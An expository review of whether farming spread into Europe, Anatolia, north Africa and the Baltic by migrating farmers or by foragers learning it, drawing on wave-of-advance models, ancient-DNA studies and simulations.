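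Suppose that farmers' numbers grow 2.6% a year faster than foragers' numbers. Farming then takes about 350 years to go from 1% to 99% of the population. If people instead copy a practice at a rate of 100% a year, so that a non-adopter living entirely among adopters takes one year on average to adopt it, the same rise takes about nine years. Both rates are illustrative.

The New Guinea figures give a more realistic rate for replacement. On the generous assumption that only clans without some useful custom die out, and that an offshoot of a randomly chosen surviving clan fills each gap, *s* is about 0.7% a year at the median extinction rate. The custom would take about 630 years to spread from 1% to half of all clans, and about 1,250 years to spread from 1% to 99%. At the highest extinction rate in the study, it would reach 99% in about 600 years, and at the lowest in about 14,000.

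Copying can be as slow as replacement, so a slow change could come from either. If foragers copied farmers at a rate of 2.6% a year, a forager living entirely among farmers would take up farming after about 38 years on average, and the share of farmers would follow exactly the same 350-year curve that the growth of farming families produces. A mixture would also give this curve, because the two rates add up. For example, the farming population might grow 1.6% a year faster than the forager population while foragers took up farming at a net rate of 1% a year. An archaeologist who knew the exact share of farmers in every decade still could not tell which of these had happened.

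How fast a practice spreads rules out some explanations. No human population can grow fast enough by births to go from 1% to 99% of a region's people in nine years. This test is weak for firms, because a successful firm can double in size within a year.

The curve also doesn't show whether the number of non-adopters fell. If 10 farmers multiply on empty land beside 990 foragers, they can reach 99% of the population with all 990 foragers still there. If the valley can feed only 1,000 people, the same rise in share leaves just 10 foragers, and only this second case is selection by replacement.

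All this assumes that everyone can meet everyone else and that *s* stays constant. Farming spread across a continent, so the standard model of its spread, the wave-of-advance model, adds movement over distance. If people did prefer to copy the majority, a new practice would spread with difficulty while rare and quickly once common. These complications change the curve, but its shape still doesn't reliably show whether the practice's users multiplied or others copied it.

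### How to tell them apart

To separate the two processes, a researcher has to follow the people and groups as well as the practice. Four kinds of observation help:

- Continuity of descent. If local people copied a practice, their descendants should still live there afterwards. Zhang and Mace describe a Himalayan region where burial rites and objects changed markedly between 3,150 and 1,250 years ago while the population's genetic lineage continued. In Bali, by contrast, genetic evidence suggests that growing villages founded new irrigation communities downstream. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* argues that these communities probably kept their parents' planting schedules and rituals, which is how a practice spreads through growth.
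- Continuity of groups and institutions. If the same villages, cemeteries, marriage rules or languages continue after the change, existing groups probably adopted the practice. If they all give way at once to those of another people, replacement is more likely. For a firm, the equivalents are its owners, staff and name.
- Exits. A non-adopter can disappear from the record by adopting the practice or by ceasing to exist. Imitation produces conversions, and replacement produces deaths, closures and dispersals.
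- Partial adoption. People who copy can take one item and leave the rest, as some foragers on the northern coast of Spain may have done when they made pottery but kept no domesticated animals. Groups that spread by growing tend to bring their whole way of life.

None of these is enough by itself. In New Guinea, clans often went extinct while lines of descent continued, so DNA alone would have misled an observer about the clans. An observer who counts exits also needs to know their causes, because groups can fail for reasons unrelated to competition. The Balinese study mentions an irrigation community that collapsed completely because of poor leadership. And migrants may drop part of their package when a crop does badly in a new climate, leaving remains that could look like those of foragers who adopted only some of the practices.

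How easily a practice spreads by copying also depends on what outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas with a good bookkeeping system. Neighbours can see an antenna on a boat and buy one, but they may never learn about the bookkeeping, which could still spread if groups of fishers without it tended to fail. By this reasoning, foragers could have copied polished axes or pots after a short visit, but they would have needed a teacher or much longer contact with farmers to learn to choose and store seed or keep a herd alive through the winter.

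### Hard cases

A forager woman who marries into a farming village and works its fields has adopted farming, so at the level of individuals this is imitation. If many women leave this way, the bands they came from may become too small to continue. Farming villages then replace forager bands even though nobody has died early, and the women may have more descendants than they would have had if they had stayed.

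Farmers' children have to learn to farm, so if all learning counted as imitation, farming could spread only by imitation. It is more useful to compare children with their parents. When farmers' children farm, the practice grows with the family, and this counts towards replacement if other families are shrinking. When foragers' children learn to farm from neighbours, the family has switched. A region could go from foraging to farming this way within a few generations without anyone giving up foraging.

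Imitation here means that an existing group adopts a practice from another, willingly or not. It therefore includes cases where conquered people survive and are forced to take up their conquerors' practice. Often the conquerors also break up the community. Richerson and colleagues describe how the Nuer, cattle-keepers in southern Sudan, expanded at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Nuer customs about the cattle a groom's family gives for a bride held together larger tribes, which could field more fighters. Nuer tribes replaced Dinka tribes, but many Dinka lineages survived by joining Nuer tribes, and their members became Nuer. Zhang and Mace give a harsher example from North America, where captives of the Comanche and their offspring became Comanche within one or two generations. It would not make sense to say that the survivors in either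 case freely chose their new way of life.

Copying out of fear of replacement matters most for the compulsion claim. Suppose a village sees two neighbours lose their land to a people with better weapons, and hurries to acquire the same weapons. It survives, so this is imitation, but it would not have copied them without the threat. If every threatened village copies in time, later historians will find no non-adopters that were destroyed, and may wrongly conclude that it was safe to decline. But the villagers may also have been wrong about the threat, as firms may be about their rivals' plans for AI, and historians cannot tell whether the threat was real by counting the villages that adopted the weapons.

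## Measuring migration against learning in Europe

Researchers can't trace individual families across prehistoric Europe, so they use mathematical models to estimate how much learning would fit two continent-wide measurements. These are how fast farming advanced and how farmers' ancestry changed with distance from Anatolia. The ancestry pattern allows for only a little learning, although the speed alone would be compatible with none or a great deal.

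### The wave of advance

In 1937 the geneticist R. A. Fisher calculated how fast a useful mutation would spread through a population strung out along a line. Biologists later applied his equation to invading species. Cavalli-Sforza had come across it while working with Fisher in Cambridge, and *A New Field of Research* describes how he applied it to farmers more than twenty years later. In the resulting wave-of-advance model, farmers multiply, and each generation moves a short distance in random directions. The edge of the farmed area then advances at a steady speed *v*:

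*v* = 2√(*aD*)

The growth rate *a* is the yearly rate at which farmers multiply on nearly empty land. The diffusion coefficient *D* measures how quickly people scatter. If everyone settles *d* kilometres from their birthplace, and *T* is the average age difference between parents and children, then *D* = *d*²/4*T*.

Farmers who multiplied without moving would fill one valley and stop there. If farmers move twice as far, they advance twice as fast, an increase that would otherwise require them to multiply four times as fast. The number of people the land can eventually feed does not appear in the formula, because the speed depends on the few families at the edge, who still have plenty of room.

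Fort calculates the speed of farming's spread from Cavalli-Sforza's original figures. Settlers on empty islands roughly doubled their numbers in each generation. With a generation of 25 years, that makes the growth rate *a* about 0.028, or 2.8% a year. African farmers moved 20 to 30 kilometres per generation, which gives a *D* of 4 to 9 square kilometres per year and a predicted speed of 0.7 to 1.0 kilometres per year. The observed speed, from 735 dated sites, is between 0.9 and 1.3 kilometres per year.

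Other data gave a worse match at first. With a growth rate of 0.032 and a *D* of 15.44, the formula gives 1.4 kilometres per year, which is too fast. But it treats children as able to set off at birth, although they live with their parents for years. Allowing for this delay divides the speed by 1 + *aT*/2, which is 1.4 here, and lowers it to 1.0 kilometres per year.

This agreement is impressive because nobody adjusted the inputs to produce it. The inputs came from people who lived thousands of years later, such as the settlers of the Bass Strait islands between Australia and Tasmania, whose numbers grew by 2.6% a year in the nineteenth century. Relying on later populations is also the method's weakness. Nobody has measured how far prehistoric farmers moved, and the published values of *D* differ by a factor of almost four.

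A match also shows only that migration could have produced the observed speed. *A New Field of Research* adds that nobody has been able to predict this speed from a purely cultural model with independently measured inputs. Pottery spread among the foragers of eastern Europe at 6 to 10 kilometres per year, several times as fast as farming. But pottery is much easier to learn, so this evidence doesn't rule out that farming spread by slow imitation.

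The formula describes an average over thousands of kilometres, but speeds varied by region. On the western Mediterranean coast, farming advanced at 7.5 to 10.6 kilometres per year, and Fort calculates that farmers there must have moved about 300 kilometres per generation. On the inland route, the front slowed from 1.6 kilometres per year in the Balkans to almost zero near the North Sea. Fort attributes the slowdown mainly to competition for space with foragers, who lived more densely in the north.

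### What learning adds to the speed

When foragers join the farmers, the front has more people to push it forward. The formula becomes:

*v* = 2√((*a* + *η*/*T*)*D*)

The new term *η* (eta) is the number of foragers per farmer who join the farming population in each generation at the edge of the farmed area, through marriage or learning. Converts have the same effect on the speed of farming's spread as extra births.

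The square root keeps this effect small. With a growth rate of 2.8% and a generation of 25 years, the front speeds up by 1.4% if one farmer in fifty brings in a forager each generation. If every farmer brought in one, converts would outnumber the natural increase of the farming families, but the front would advance only 56% faster.

The cultural effect is the percentage of the front speed that is due to learning:

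cultural effect = (actual speed − speed without learning) / actual speed × 100

If migration alone would have advanced the front at 0.8 kilometres per year and it in fact moved at 1.0, the cultural effect is 20%. This is a share of the front's speed. The share of farmers who were converts, and the share of their ancestry that came from foragers, could each be much higher or lower.

Fort (2012), in *Synthesis between demic and cultural diffusion in the Neolithic transition in Europe*, put the cultural effect at about 40%. The archaeological data allow anything from zero to 48%, because both the observed speed of the front and the speed farmers would have reached alone are uncertain. Farmers' numbers may have grown by 2.3% to 3.3% a year, and a generation may have lasted 29 to 35 years, so farmers alone would have advanced at 0.68 to 0.92 kilometres per year. The higher figure falls within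 the observed range of 0.9 to 1.3, so learning need not have contributed anything. If farmers alone advanced at 0.68 and the front moved at 1.3, learning accounts for 48% of the speed.

The upper limit also depends on which living people stand in for prehistoric farmers. The 48% figure uses the distances moved by the Issongos of the Central African Republic and allows each farmer to convert up to 2.5 foragers per generation. With another population's distances, the maximum falls to 30%. *The Neolithic spread in Europe* (Fort, 2025) used a census of the Yanomamö, who grow crops in the Amazon forest, to compare the birthplaces of 257 pairs of parents and children. These distances allow at most 0.4 converts per farmer instead of 2.5. More radiocarbon dates would narrow the estimate of the observed speed, but the upper limit would still depend on which population is used.

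### How the genetic verdict changed

Genetic estimates changed much more than the archaeological ones. In the 1990s, geneticists found that many mitochondrial lineages of living Europeans were far older than farming. Some concluded that these lineages had been in Europe since the first modern humans arrived, and that local foragers had therefore learned to farm. Guido Barbujani and colleagues objected that a mutation can be much older than the migration that brings it to a region. A farmer leaving Anatolia 8,600 years ago would also have carried mutations tens of thousands of years old.

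Around 2002, estimates of the Near Eastern farmers' contribution to the ancestry of living Europeans ranged from about 20% to about 50%. Researchers often took maternal lineages as evidence that farming spread by learning, and paternal lineages as evidence that it spread by migration. Rasteiro and Chikhi (2013), in *Female and Male Perspectives on the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, applied one method to both and found the same pattern. The farmers' contribution was close to total in Greece and Cyprus and about three-quarters in Romania, but it dropped to 30% in France and 20% in Spain. Individual estimates had wide margins of error and were based on modern populations, which later migrations had altered.

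In 2009, Bramanti and colleagues found that the mitochondrial DNA of foragers and early farmers was too different for them to have been one continuous population. Rasteiro and Chikhi repeated this test with simulations. When they treated foragers and farmers as a single population that mated at random, differences as large as the observed ones appeared in at most 1.8% of runs. When they let the two groups live apart for tens of thousands of years, such differences became common. They considered the first model far too simple, but their result also suggests that farmers and foragers had separate histories. It does not show how many foragers later joined the farmers.

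Studies of whole genomes then found that more than 90% of early European farmers' ancestry came from an Anatolian source. Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017) point out in *The ancient cline of haplogroup K* that the percentage of ancestry inherited from foragers is different from the percentage of farmers who had anything to do with foragers. A village in Germany with 7% forager ancestry might owe most of it to marriages many generations earlier in Hungary.

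To estimate how many farmers had children with foragers, researchers tracked a single mitochondrial haplogroup, K. It was common among the first farmers of Syria and almost absent among European foragers, so every forager woman who joined the farmers diluted it. In data on 513 Neolithic individuals, K became rarer with distance from Syria. The researchers then simulated the spread of farming across a grid of squares 50 kilometres wide, varying the share of farmers who had children with a forager. K stayed equally common everywhere when there was no mixing and nearly vanished in the west when there was too much. The simulation best matched the data when about 2% of farmers in each generation had children with a forager, with a range of 1% to 3%.

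This method works better than measuring speed because a little mixing changes the frequency of K a great deal but hardly changes the speed. Its main weakness in 2017 was the small number of skeletons, including only nine from Sweden.

A later study by Fort and Joaquim Pérez-Losada had enough data to separate the two routes. Fort's *Interbreeding and demic diffusion in the spread of the Neolithic in Europe* (2024) reports that about 3.6% of farmers mixed with foragers on each route, or 1% to 8% allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. A Y-chromosome haplogroup common among farmers gave a similar figure on the inland route, which is evidence against the idea that farmers took in forager women but no forager men.

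Fort's estimates of the cultural effect are less settled. The 2017 result corresponds to a cultural effect of 0.7% to 2.3%, but in the 2024 talk Fort gave 2% to 24%. In his later review, he returns to the narrower range and warns that it is probably too narrow. The simulation behind that range assumes that 38% of farmers never move and that the rest move exactly 50 kilometres.

### A simulated Europe

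LaPolice and colleagues combined the speed of the front with whole-genome data. They began with equations for three groups of people along a 3,000-kilometre line: farmers descended from the original farmers, farmers descended from local foragers, and foragers. Each equation gives the rate at which one group's density changes at each point on the line. People move along the line at random, and each group grows by up to 3% a year until the land is full. Foragers who learn to farm join the farmers of forager descent.

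At the start, farmers occupied the first 200 kilometres of the line and foragers the rest, at a twentieth of the farmers' density. LaPolice and colleagues set *D* so that the front would advance one kilometre per year without learning. They then added learning and ran the model until no foragers remained. At a learning rate of 0.004 a year, the original farmers' share of ancestry, averaged over the whole line, had already fallen to about half. In real Neolithic Europe, that share was above 75%.

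These equations treat people as a kind of fluid and follow only one gene, so the next step was a simulation of individuals. Each simulated person had a location, an age, a way of life and a pair of chromosomes with 247 markers each, from which the program could calculate the person's share of farmer ancestry. Every simulated year went roughly as follows:

1. Everyone moved a random distance, usually less than 10 kilometres north or south and less than 10 east or west.
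2. Adults looked for a mate within 10 kilometres, either in their own group or regardless of group. The child of a farmer and a forager became a farmer.
3. Each forager had a chance of taking up farming, equal to the learning rate multiplied by the farmers' share of the people within 10 kilometres.
4. Some people died, with a probability that depended on their age and on how crowded the area was. The basic death rates came from Neolithic skeletons.

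LaPolice and colleagues estimated the ancestry of 1,531 ancient individuals. They kept the 618 whose estimates had a good fit and a narrow margin of error, and who had no more than 5% ancestry from the later steppe migrations. Farmer ancestry among these people fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometres from central Anatolia. Distance explained a little over a third of the variation. Four people, three from Germany and one from Spain, had less than 25% farmer ancestry, and archaeologists had found all four in forager or mixed settings.

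The learning rate that best matched this pattern on a map of Europe was 0.001 a year. At that rate, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year at the edge of the farmed area, where nearly everybody was a forager. Where farmers had already taken over, each remaining forager had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of becoming a farmer, or about 4% over forty years.

The estimate's order of magnitude looks fairly secure, but its exact value does not. The published margin of error is only about 1%, but it covers little more than the uncertainty in measuring ancestry. Using a different set of skeletons to estimate death rates lowered the result by 30%. LaPolice and colleagues' estimates ranged from about 0.0007 to 0.0013 across all the maps, routes and periods they tried. They prefer 0.0007 for the expansion itself because it comes from the earliest individuals, who lived before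 forager ancestry rose again in the later Neolithic.

Marriage between farmers and foragers could have produced the same pattern. If no forager learned farming from a neighbour, the pattern best matches a population in which people chose a mate from their own group about 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time they chose regardless of group, so not all of those couples were mixed.

The learning rate of 0.001 and the 2% are both upper limits, because each accounts for all the forager ancestry by itself. The first assumes that farmers and foragers never had children together, and the second assumes that foragers never learned farming in any other way. Both probably happened, so each was probably rarer than its limit, but the DNA cannot show how much of the ancestry came from each.

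At a learning rate of 0.001, the cultural effect is 0.5%, so learning contributed about five metres a year to the speed of a front that advanced one kilometre a year.

| Estimate | Evidence | Foragers who joined, per 100 farmers and generation | Cultural effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Front speed | 0–250 | 0–48% |
| Isern and colleagues | Haplogroup K | 1–3 | 0.7–2.3% |
| Fort | Haplogroup K, by route | 1–8 | 2–24% |
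| LaPolice and colleagues | Whole genomes | About 2.5 | 0.5% |

The genetic estimates agree well, even though they use different parts of the genome. However, they are not fully independent, because they all use some form of the wave-of-advance model. Isern and colleagues and LaPolice and colleagues also both assume that farmers lived at twenty times the population density of foragers. If the model has an important flaw, all the estimates could be wrong.

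### Migration that leaves local ancestry in place

LaPolice and colleagues also modeled learning rates much higher than any that would fit Europe. At rates between 0.005 and 0.1 a year, farming still spread mainly because farmers had children and moved, and learning accounted for less than half of the front's speed. But except near the starting point, the farmers ended up with mostly local forager ancestry. Learning became the main source of the front's speed only at rates above 0.1.

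Suppose that farming families at the edge grow by 3% a year and also convert foragers at a rate of 1% a year. By the simple formula, the front advances 15% faster than it would without learning, so the cultural effect, which is learning's share of the speed, is 13%. But one in every four people added to the farming population at the edge is a convert, and their forager ancestry builds up as farming spreads from one valley to the next. In the simulations, learning rates above 0.01 reduced the first farmers' ancestry almost to nothing at the far end of the map.

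Rasteiro and Chikhi cite an earlier calculation that makes the same point without a learning rate. In it, 90% of the founders of each new settlement come from the previous farming settlement and 10% are local foragers. The original farmers' ancestry falls to 81% in the second settlement, less than half in the seventh, and less than a tenth in the twenty-second, even though 90% of the founders at each step are migrants from a farming settlement.

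This undermines a common argument. When farming or another practice appears in a region and its people's ancestry hardly changes, geneticists have often concluded that the locals copied it. They have argued this about the first spread of farming within southwest Asia and about the Bell Beaker culture, named for its pots, which spread between Spain and central Europe more than 4,000 years ago with little genetic change. LaPolice and colleagues reply that growing and moving populations could have spread both the farming and the Beaker culture if they took in enough local people on the way. They show that this is possible in principle, but did not simulate either case.

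A large change in ancestry, like the one in Europe, is hard to explain if many foragers became farmers and had descendants. Such a change is therefore strong evidence against widespread learning, much stronger than continuity in ancestry is against migration.

The meaning of "mainly migration" also becomes unclear. LaPolice and colleagues note that earlier simulations produced waves that were mainly cultural in genetic terms and mainly demic in archaeological terms. Both descriptions are correct, because the first refers to the farmers' ancestry and the second to the speed of the front. The cultural effect is the right measure of what set the pace. But a cultural effect of 13% would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether foragers could join the farmers and leave descendants, since almost everyone at the far end of the map might descend from foragers who had joined.

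Even ancestry does not show how many foragers became farmers. A few who did so early and had many descendants can leave as much DNA as many who did so late and had few. A region with strong genetic continuity may therefore have had many foragers who never farmed and left no descendants.

### What the model takes for granted

LaPolice and colleagues set the maximum population density at 0.064 people per square kilometre for foragers and 1.28 for farmers. They took both figures from earlier literature and applied them everywhere. Foragers were actually more numerous in the north and at good fishing sites, so a continental average could miss regions where many of them took up farming.

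The densities also determine what happens to the foragers. In the simulation, farmers add to the crowding that foragers experience, and foragers tolerate much less crowding than farmers do. A forager surrounded by farmers at full density therefore dies at twenty times the normal rate. The model assumes this decline, based on the idea that the two groups competed for land, so a good match with the DNA cannot confirm that real foragers disappeared for that reason. If they survived longer beside the farmers than the model assumes, they had more time to learn, and an even lower learning rate would probably fit.

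The ancestry analysis models people as a mixture of only two sources, early farmers and western foragers. LaPolice and colleagues left out people who did not fit this mixture, so their result provides little information about the parts of eastern Europe where foragers had other origins. They got similar results when they used Anatolian instead of Balkan farmers as the reference group, which suggests that the choice of farmers made little difference.

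Some other simplifications seem less serious. Nobody in the model gives up farming, although some real farmers may have gone back to foraging. When LaPolice and colleagues let the children of mixed couples follow either parent's way of life, the ancestry pattern barely changed. They also used a bell curve to set how far people moved. This fits living farmers poorly, because most stay close to home and a few go very far.

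The most important limit is that the learning rate combines contact with readiness to learn. In the theory behind the model, it is the number of farmers a forager meets who might teach farming, multiplied by the chance of learning from each. A rate of 0.001 a year could mean ten meetings a year with one chance in 10,000 each time, or one meeting in a hundred years with one chance in ten. The same rate could therefore describe foragers who knew farmers well and almost always carried on as before, or foragers who were quite ready to learn but hardly ever had the opportunity.

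LaPolice and colleagues stress that they cannot separate willing converts from unwilling ones. They mention competition for resources, economic dependence and signs of Neolithic violence as possible sources of pressure. They would count both a forager who asked a neighbour for seed and a captive put to work in the neighbour's field as converts.

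## Where foragers took up farming themselves

A learning rate of one in a thousand is an average over a continent and several thousand years, so many of the first farmers in some places could still have come from forager families. Geneticists have found several such places. Most are at the edges of the expansion into Europe or outside it, and in nearly all of them people adopted some parts of farming but not others.

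### Anatolia before the move into Europe

Farming reached central Anatolia by about 8300 BCE, somewhat later than the Fertile Crescent. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* (Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues, 2019) tested whether migrants had brought it by comparing the DNA of a forager who died at Pınarbaşı about 15,000 years ago with that of five early farmers from the village of Boncuklu. About 90% of the farmers' ancestry came from a population like the forager's, and the rest resembled that of early farmers in Iran. The researchers concluded that local foragers had adopted the plants, ideas and technology of farming.

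The estimated local share has since fallen. *Out-of-Anatolia* (Koptekin, Dilek and colleagues, 2025) used early farmers from Upper Mesopotamia, around the upper Tigris and Euphrates, as the outside source, and estimated that the ancestry of Boncuklu's farmers was about 65% local and 35% eastern. The Upper Mesopotamians were probably more similar to the Anatolians than the earlier outside source was, so more of their ancestry is needed to account for the same difference.

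On either estimate, most of the farmers' ancestry was local. But the forager lived some 5,000 years before the farmers, so the eastern ancestry could have arrived at any time in between, with farming or long before it. Feldman and colleagues say they could not tell whether people brought it in a short, massive migration or gradually, in small numbers.

The evidence from western Anatolia is closer in time to the events. Villages had appeared farther east by about 9000 BCE, but the west had nothing comparable for the next 2,000 years. Koptekin and colleagues sequenced 30 genomes from five western sites and from Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in central Anatolia. The oldest, from Girmeler in the southwest, dates to about 7700 BCE. Its DNA was so badly preserved that they could read only about a tenth of the genome.

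The people of Girmeler had a lime-plastered floor, hearths, sickle blades and wheat, and they buried their dead with the limbs bent, which suggests contact with central Anatolian villages. They also fished, and they had very little of the obsidian that central Anatolians used for tools. The Girmeler individual was genetically almost indistinguishable from the Pınarbaşı forager and had no detectable Upper Mesopotamian ancestry. The community seems to have picked up some of its neighbours' habits without having children with them. However, the genetic evidence is a single genome, and sickles and wheat do not amount to a farming economy.

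Full farming villages appeared in western Anatolia after about 7000 BCE, and most had people of mixed ancestry. In the northwest and southwest, 28–53% of their ancestry was local and the rest resembled that of people at Çatalhöyük. One person at Aktopraklık, who died about 6600 BCE, still had the local foragers' genetic profile, so some locals evidently joined villages before their families had mixed with the newcomers. Nobody sampled from western Anatolia after 6500 BCE has that profile. Either the local foragers had merged with the farmers within a few centuries, or some had stayed apart and later disappeared.

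This mixed population went on to Europe. In Greece, its first stop, Koptekin and colleagues found no additional ancestry from local foragers, using a method that would have detected a contribution of 10% or more. Nobody has yet sampled those foragers. Still, farming seems to have spread mainly by copying at Girmeler, by a merger of peoples in the western Anatolian villages and by migration across the Aegean, all within about 1,500 years.

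### Did villages that shared ancestors share customs?

Koptekin and colleagues also compared genes with material culture. They recorded from the archaeological literature whether each of 58 traits was present at each site, including types of burial, house, pot and stone tool, and sources of obsidian. They had both these records and DNA for 16 settlements dating from 7000 to 5800 BCE. To measure the cultural distance between two settlements, they took all the traits found at one or both and calculated the share found at only one.

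Settlements that were further apart genetically were also somewhat further apart culturally, with a correlation of 0.26. But both kinds of distance grew with geographic distance. After the researchers controlled for geography, the correlation between genes and culture was −0.03, effectively zero. When they controlled for genes instead, the correlation between culture and geography stayed at 0.49. Villagers seem to have had much the same things as their neighbors, whatever their neighbors' ancestry. For example, simple round huts, which some archaeologists had taken as a sign of local foragers, were no more common where local ancestry was high.

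This test is coarse because it combines several centuries of each settlement's life into a single record. It also can't rule out small movements of people, such as marriages into the next village, which carry customs without changing the average ancestry of either place. The result shows that burial customs and pots passed easily between farming communities, but because all 16 settlements were already Neolithic, it is much weaker evidence about how foragers became farmers.

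### Half-farmers in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands

Europe's best-documented case of adoption comes from the low country around the mouths of the Rhine and the Meuse. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) analyses 112 people who lived there and in nearby parts of Belgium and Germany between 8500 and 1700 BCE. Farmers of the Linear Pottery culture reached the southern edge of the region about 5500 BCE and settled on loess, a fertile wind-blown soil. The land north of the loess was made up of river channels, peat bogs and dunes. People there lived on the dry ridges and mainly hunted, fished and gathered, but by about 4200 BCE they also farmed.

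The earliest of these part-time farmers, from between 4400 and 3800 BCE, varied widely in ancestry. A mother and daughter buried at Nieuwegein had only forager ancestors. One other person had 84% forager ancestry, and the remaining seven had between 37% and 63%. The share of forager ancestry later held at about 40–50% for some 1,500 years. In most of central and western Europe, the arrival of farming had pushed it below 30%. The wetlands kept their high forager ancestry about 3,000 years longer than most European regions.

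The farmer ancestry came mainly from women. A woman has two X chromosomes and a man has one, so any X chromosome has spent about two-thirds of its history in women. Farmer ancestry was clearly higher on the X than on the other chromosomes. All 43 men from the earlier Neolithic had Y chromosomes of kinds common among foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lines, traced through mitochondrial DNA, probably came from farmers.

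Olalde and colleagues infer that forager communities took in women from farming villages, and that these women probably brought knowledge of farming with them. The first part of this inference, which rests on genetics, is strong. If one man in ten had inherited a farmer's Y chromosome, a random sample of 43 men would have included no such man only about 1% of the time. Farmers had absorbed some foragers on their way from Anatolia, so a few of the "forager" Y chromosomes may have come from farming villages, but that would not explain the X chromosomes.

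The other half of the inference, that these women taught foragers to farm, is plausible but not directly shown. A woman raised in a farming village would have known how to choose seed and look after animals, and she would have stayed long enough to teach it. But traders or visiting relatives could have taught the same things, and the skeletons don't show who did. The DNA also doesn't show whether the women came as wives or captives.

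These marriages, if that is what they were, don't fit the usual categories well. Fort and colleagues count mixed marriages as cultural diffusion, but they have in mind foragers who join a farming population, whereas in the wetlands farmers joined foragers. A few migrants brought farming into communities that stayed where they were.

Olalde and colleagues suggest that the land kept these communities from switching entirely to farming. Linear Pottery farming suited loess but not a river delta, which had plenty of fish and game anyway. The waterways also connected the wetland people with one another, often more closely than with farmers who lived nearer but on dry ground. Even so, three people who lived at Tiel around 3700 BCE, or their parents, had probably moved in from the southeast. The three had only about 20% forager ancestry, and their settlement's pottery and stone tools resembled those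 of farmers there.

### The Bell Beaker sequel

The wetland communities changed little during one large migration. From about 3000 BCE, people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black Sea spread across much of northern Europe, along with a style of pottery called Corded Ware. Villagers in the western Netherlands adopted the pottery but not the burial customs that accompanied it elsewhere. Of three people sampled from these villages, one had no steppe ancestry, and the other two got only 12–16% of their ancestry from Corded Ware migrants.

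The Bell Beaker culture appeared in the region after 2500 BCE. The 13 people sampled from it got 82–87% of their ancestry from outside the region and the rest from the old local population. This time the newcomers included both men and women. Beaker users from the region then crossed to Britain, where they replaced at least 90% of the existing ancestry.

Nobody knows what set this off. Several centuries may separate the last villagers sampled from the first Beaker users, so the change could have been more gradual than it looks. Failure to farm is a poor explanation, because the wetland people had been farming more intensively, with a plough, since about 3000 BCE, and the newcomers lived by a similar mixture of farming and some hunting. Britain's population, which descended largely from farmers, lost even more of its ancestry. Taking up farming did not permanently protect a people's line of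 descent, and a later collapse in ancestry is not evidence that they had adopted too little farming.

### Migrants and learners in north Africa

The first genomes of early Neolithic people in Morocco pointed to the wrong conclusion about how farming began there. They came from a single site, Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa, in the centre of the country, where people had barley and pottery like that of Mediterranean Europe by about 5100 BCE. These people's ancestry appeared to be entirely local and closely matched that of foragers who had lived in Morocco some 8,000 years earlier. This supported the view that local foragers had started farming themselves, using ideas from across the sea.

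Simões, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant*, then sequenced the genomes of nine people from four Moroccan sites. Four came from Kaf Taht el-Ghar, near the Strait of Gibraltar, where farming began somewhat earlier, about 5400 BCE. People there had several kinds of cereal, domestic animals and the same shell-impressed pottery as farmers in Spain. About 72% of their ancestry was Anatolian, 18% was local and 10% came from European foragers. The migrants had most likely crossed from southern Spain, which is now 13 kilometres away, because they would not have picked up European forager ancestry if they had come along the African coast.

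Migrants introduced farming to Morocco, and foragers farther inland took up parts of it. The two groups lived in the same region for at least 300 years. According to Simões and colleagues, knowledge passed mainly from the migrants to the foragers, while genes passed only from the foragers to the migrants.

The second part of that needs a small correction. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the people from Ifri n'Amr o'Moussa and reports about 5% European farmer ancestry in one and 10% in another. Both lived about 200 years later than the others from the site. The lengths of their inherited stretches of DNA suggest that the mixing took place 8 to 13 generations before they lived. A few migrants had evidently had children in the local community too.

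Lipson and colleagues sequenced nine people from Tunisia and Algeria. At Doukanet el Khoutifa, a Tunisian village occupied from about 5000 BCE, people kept sheep or goats and some cattle, but excavators have found no domesticated plants. Like the foragers before them, the villagers ate land snails, made the same kinds of stone tools and had some of their teeth pulled out. The two people with the most local ancestry had about 92%, and the rest came from European farmers. Three others had about three-quarters local ancestry, and most of the rest came from the Levant, where their livestock probably originated.

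Lipson and colleagues suggest several reasons why so much local ancestry persisted in Tunisia. Foragers there may have been more numerous than in Morocco, and they may have survived a cold spell about 6200 BCE better than foragers north of the Mediterranean. The land may also have been poorly suited to crops and attracted few farmers. The last reason fits the archaeology best, because crop farming did not develop in the region until much later.

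A second migration had reached Morocco's Atlantic coast, farther west, by about 4400 BCE. Simões and colleagues estimate that people buried there at Skhirat had about three-quarters Levantine ancestry. They had probably come as cattle herding spread across the Sahara. Within about a thousand years, Morocco had had farmers from Spain, foragers who copied them, and herders from the east.

### The Baltic, where foragers mostly declined

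The eastern Baltic once looked like a clear case of foragers adopting farming. *The Neolithic Transition in the Baltic Was Not Driven by Admixture* (Jones, Zarina and colleagues, 2017) reports the genomes of six people who lived at different times over 3,500 years and were buried at Zvejnieki, in Latvia, and of two people from the Dnieper River in Ukraine. None had any detectable ancestry from Anatolian farmers. One of the Neolithic Latvians closely resembled the foragers buried there earlier, and so did the Neolithic Ukrainian.

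In central Europe, pottery and farming arrived together. But in Latvia and Ukraine, archaeologists date the Neolithic from the first pottery, and the people who used it kept hunting and fishing for thousands of years. The continuity in ancestry therefore shows only that foragers there took up pottery.

The most recent grave in the Latvian series, from shortly after 3000 BCE, contained a chisel made from the bone of a sheep or goat. Jones and colleagues thought that local people might have adopted farming by then or just traded with farmers. Migration now seems the better explanation, because the person in the grave had a Corded Ware burial and some ancestry that probably came from the steppe. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region*, which added data from 38 people, concludes that foraging remained the main way of life in the eastern Baltic until about 3000 BCE, when migrants from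 the steppe brought herding.

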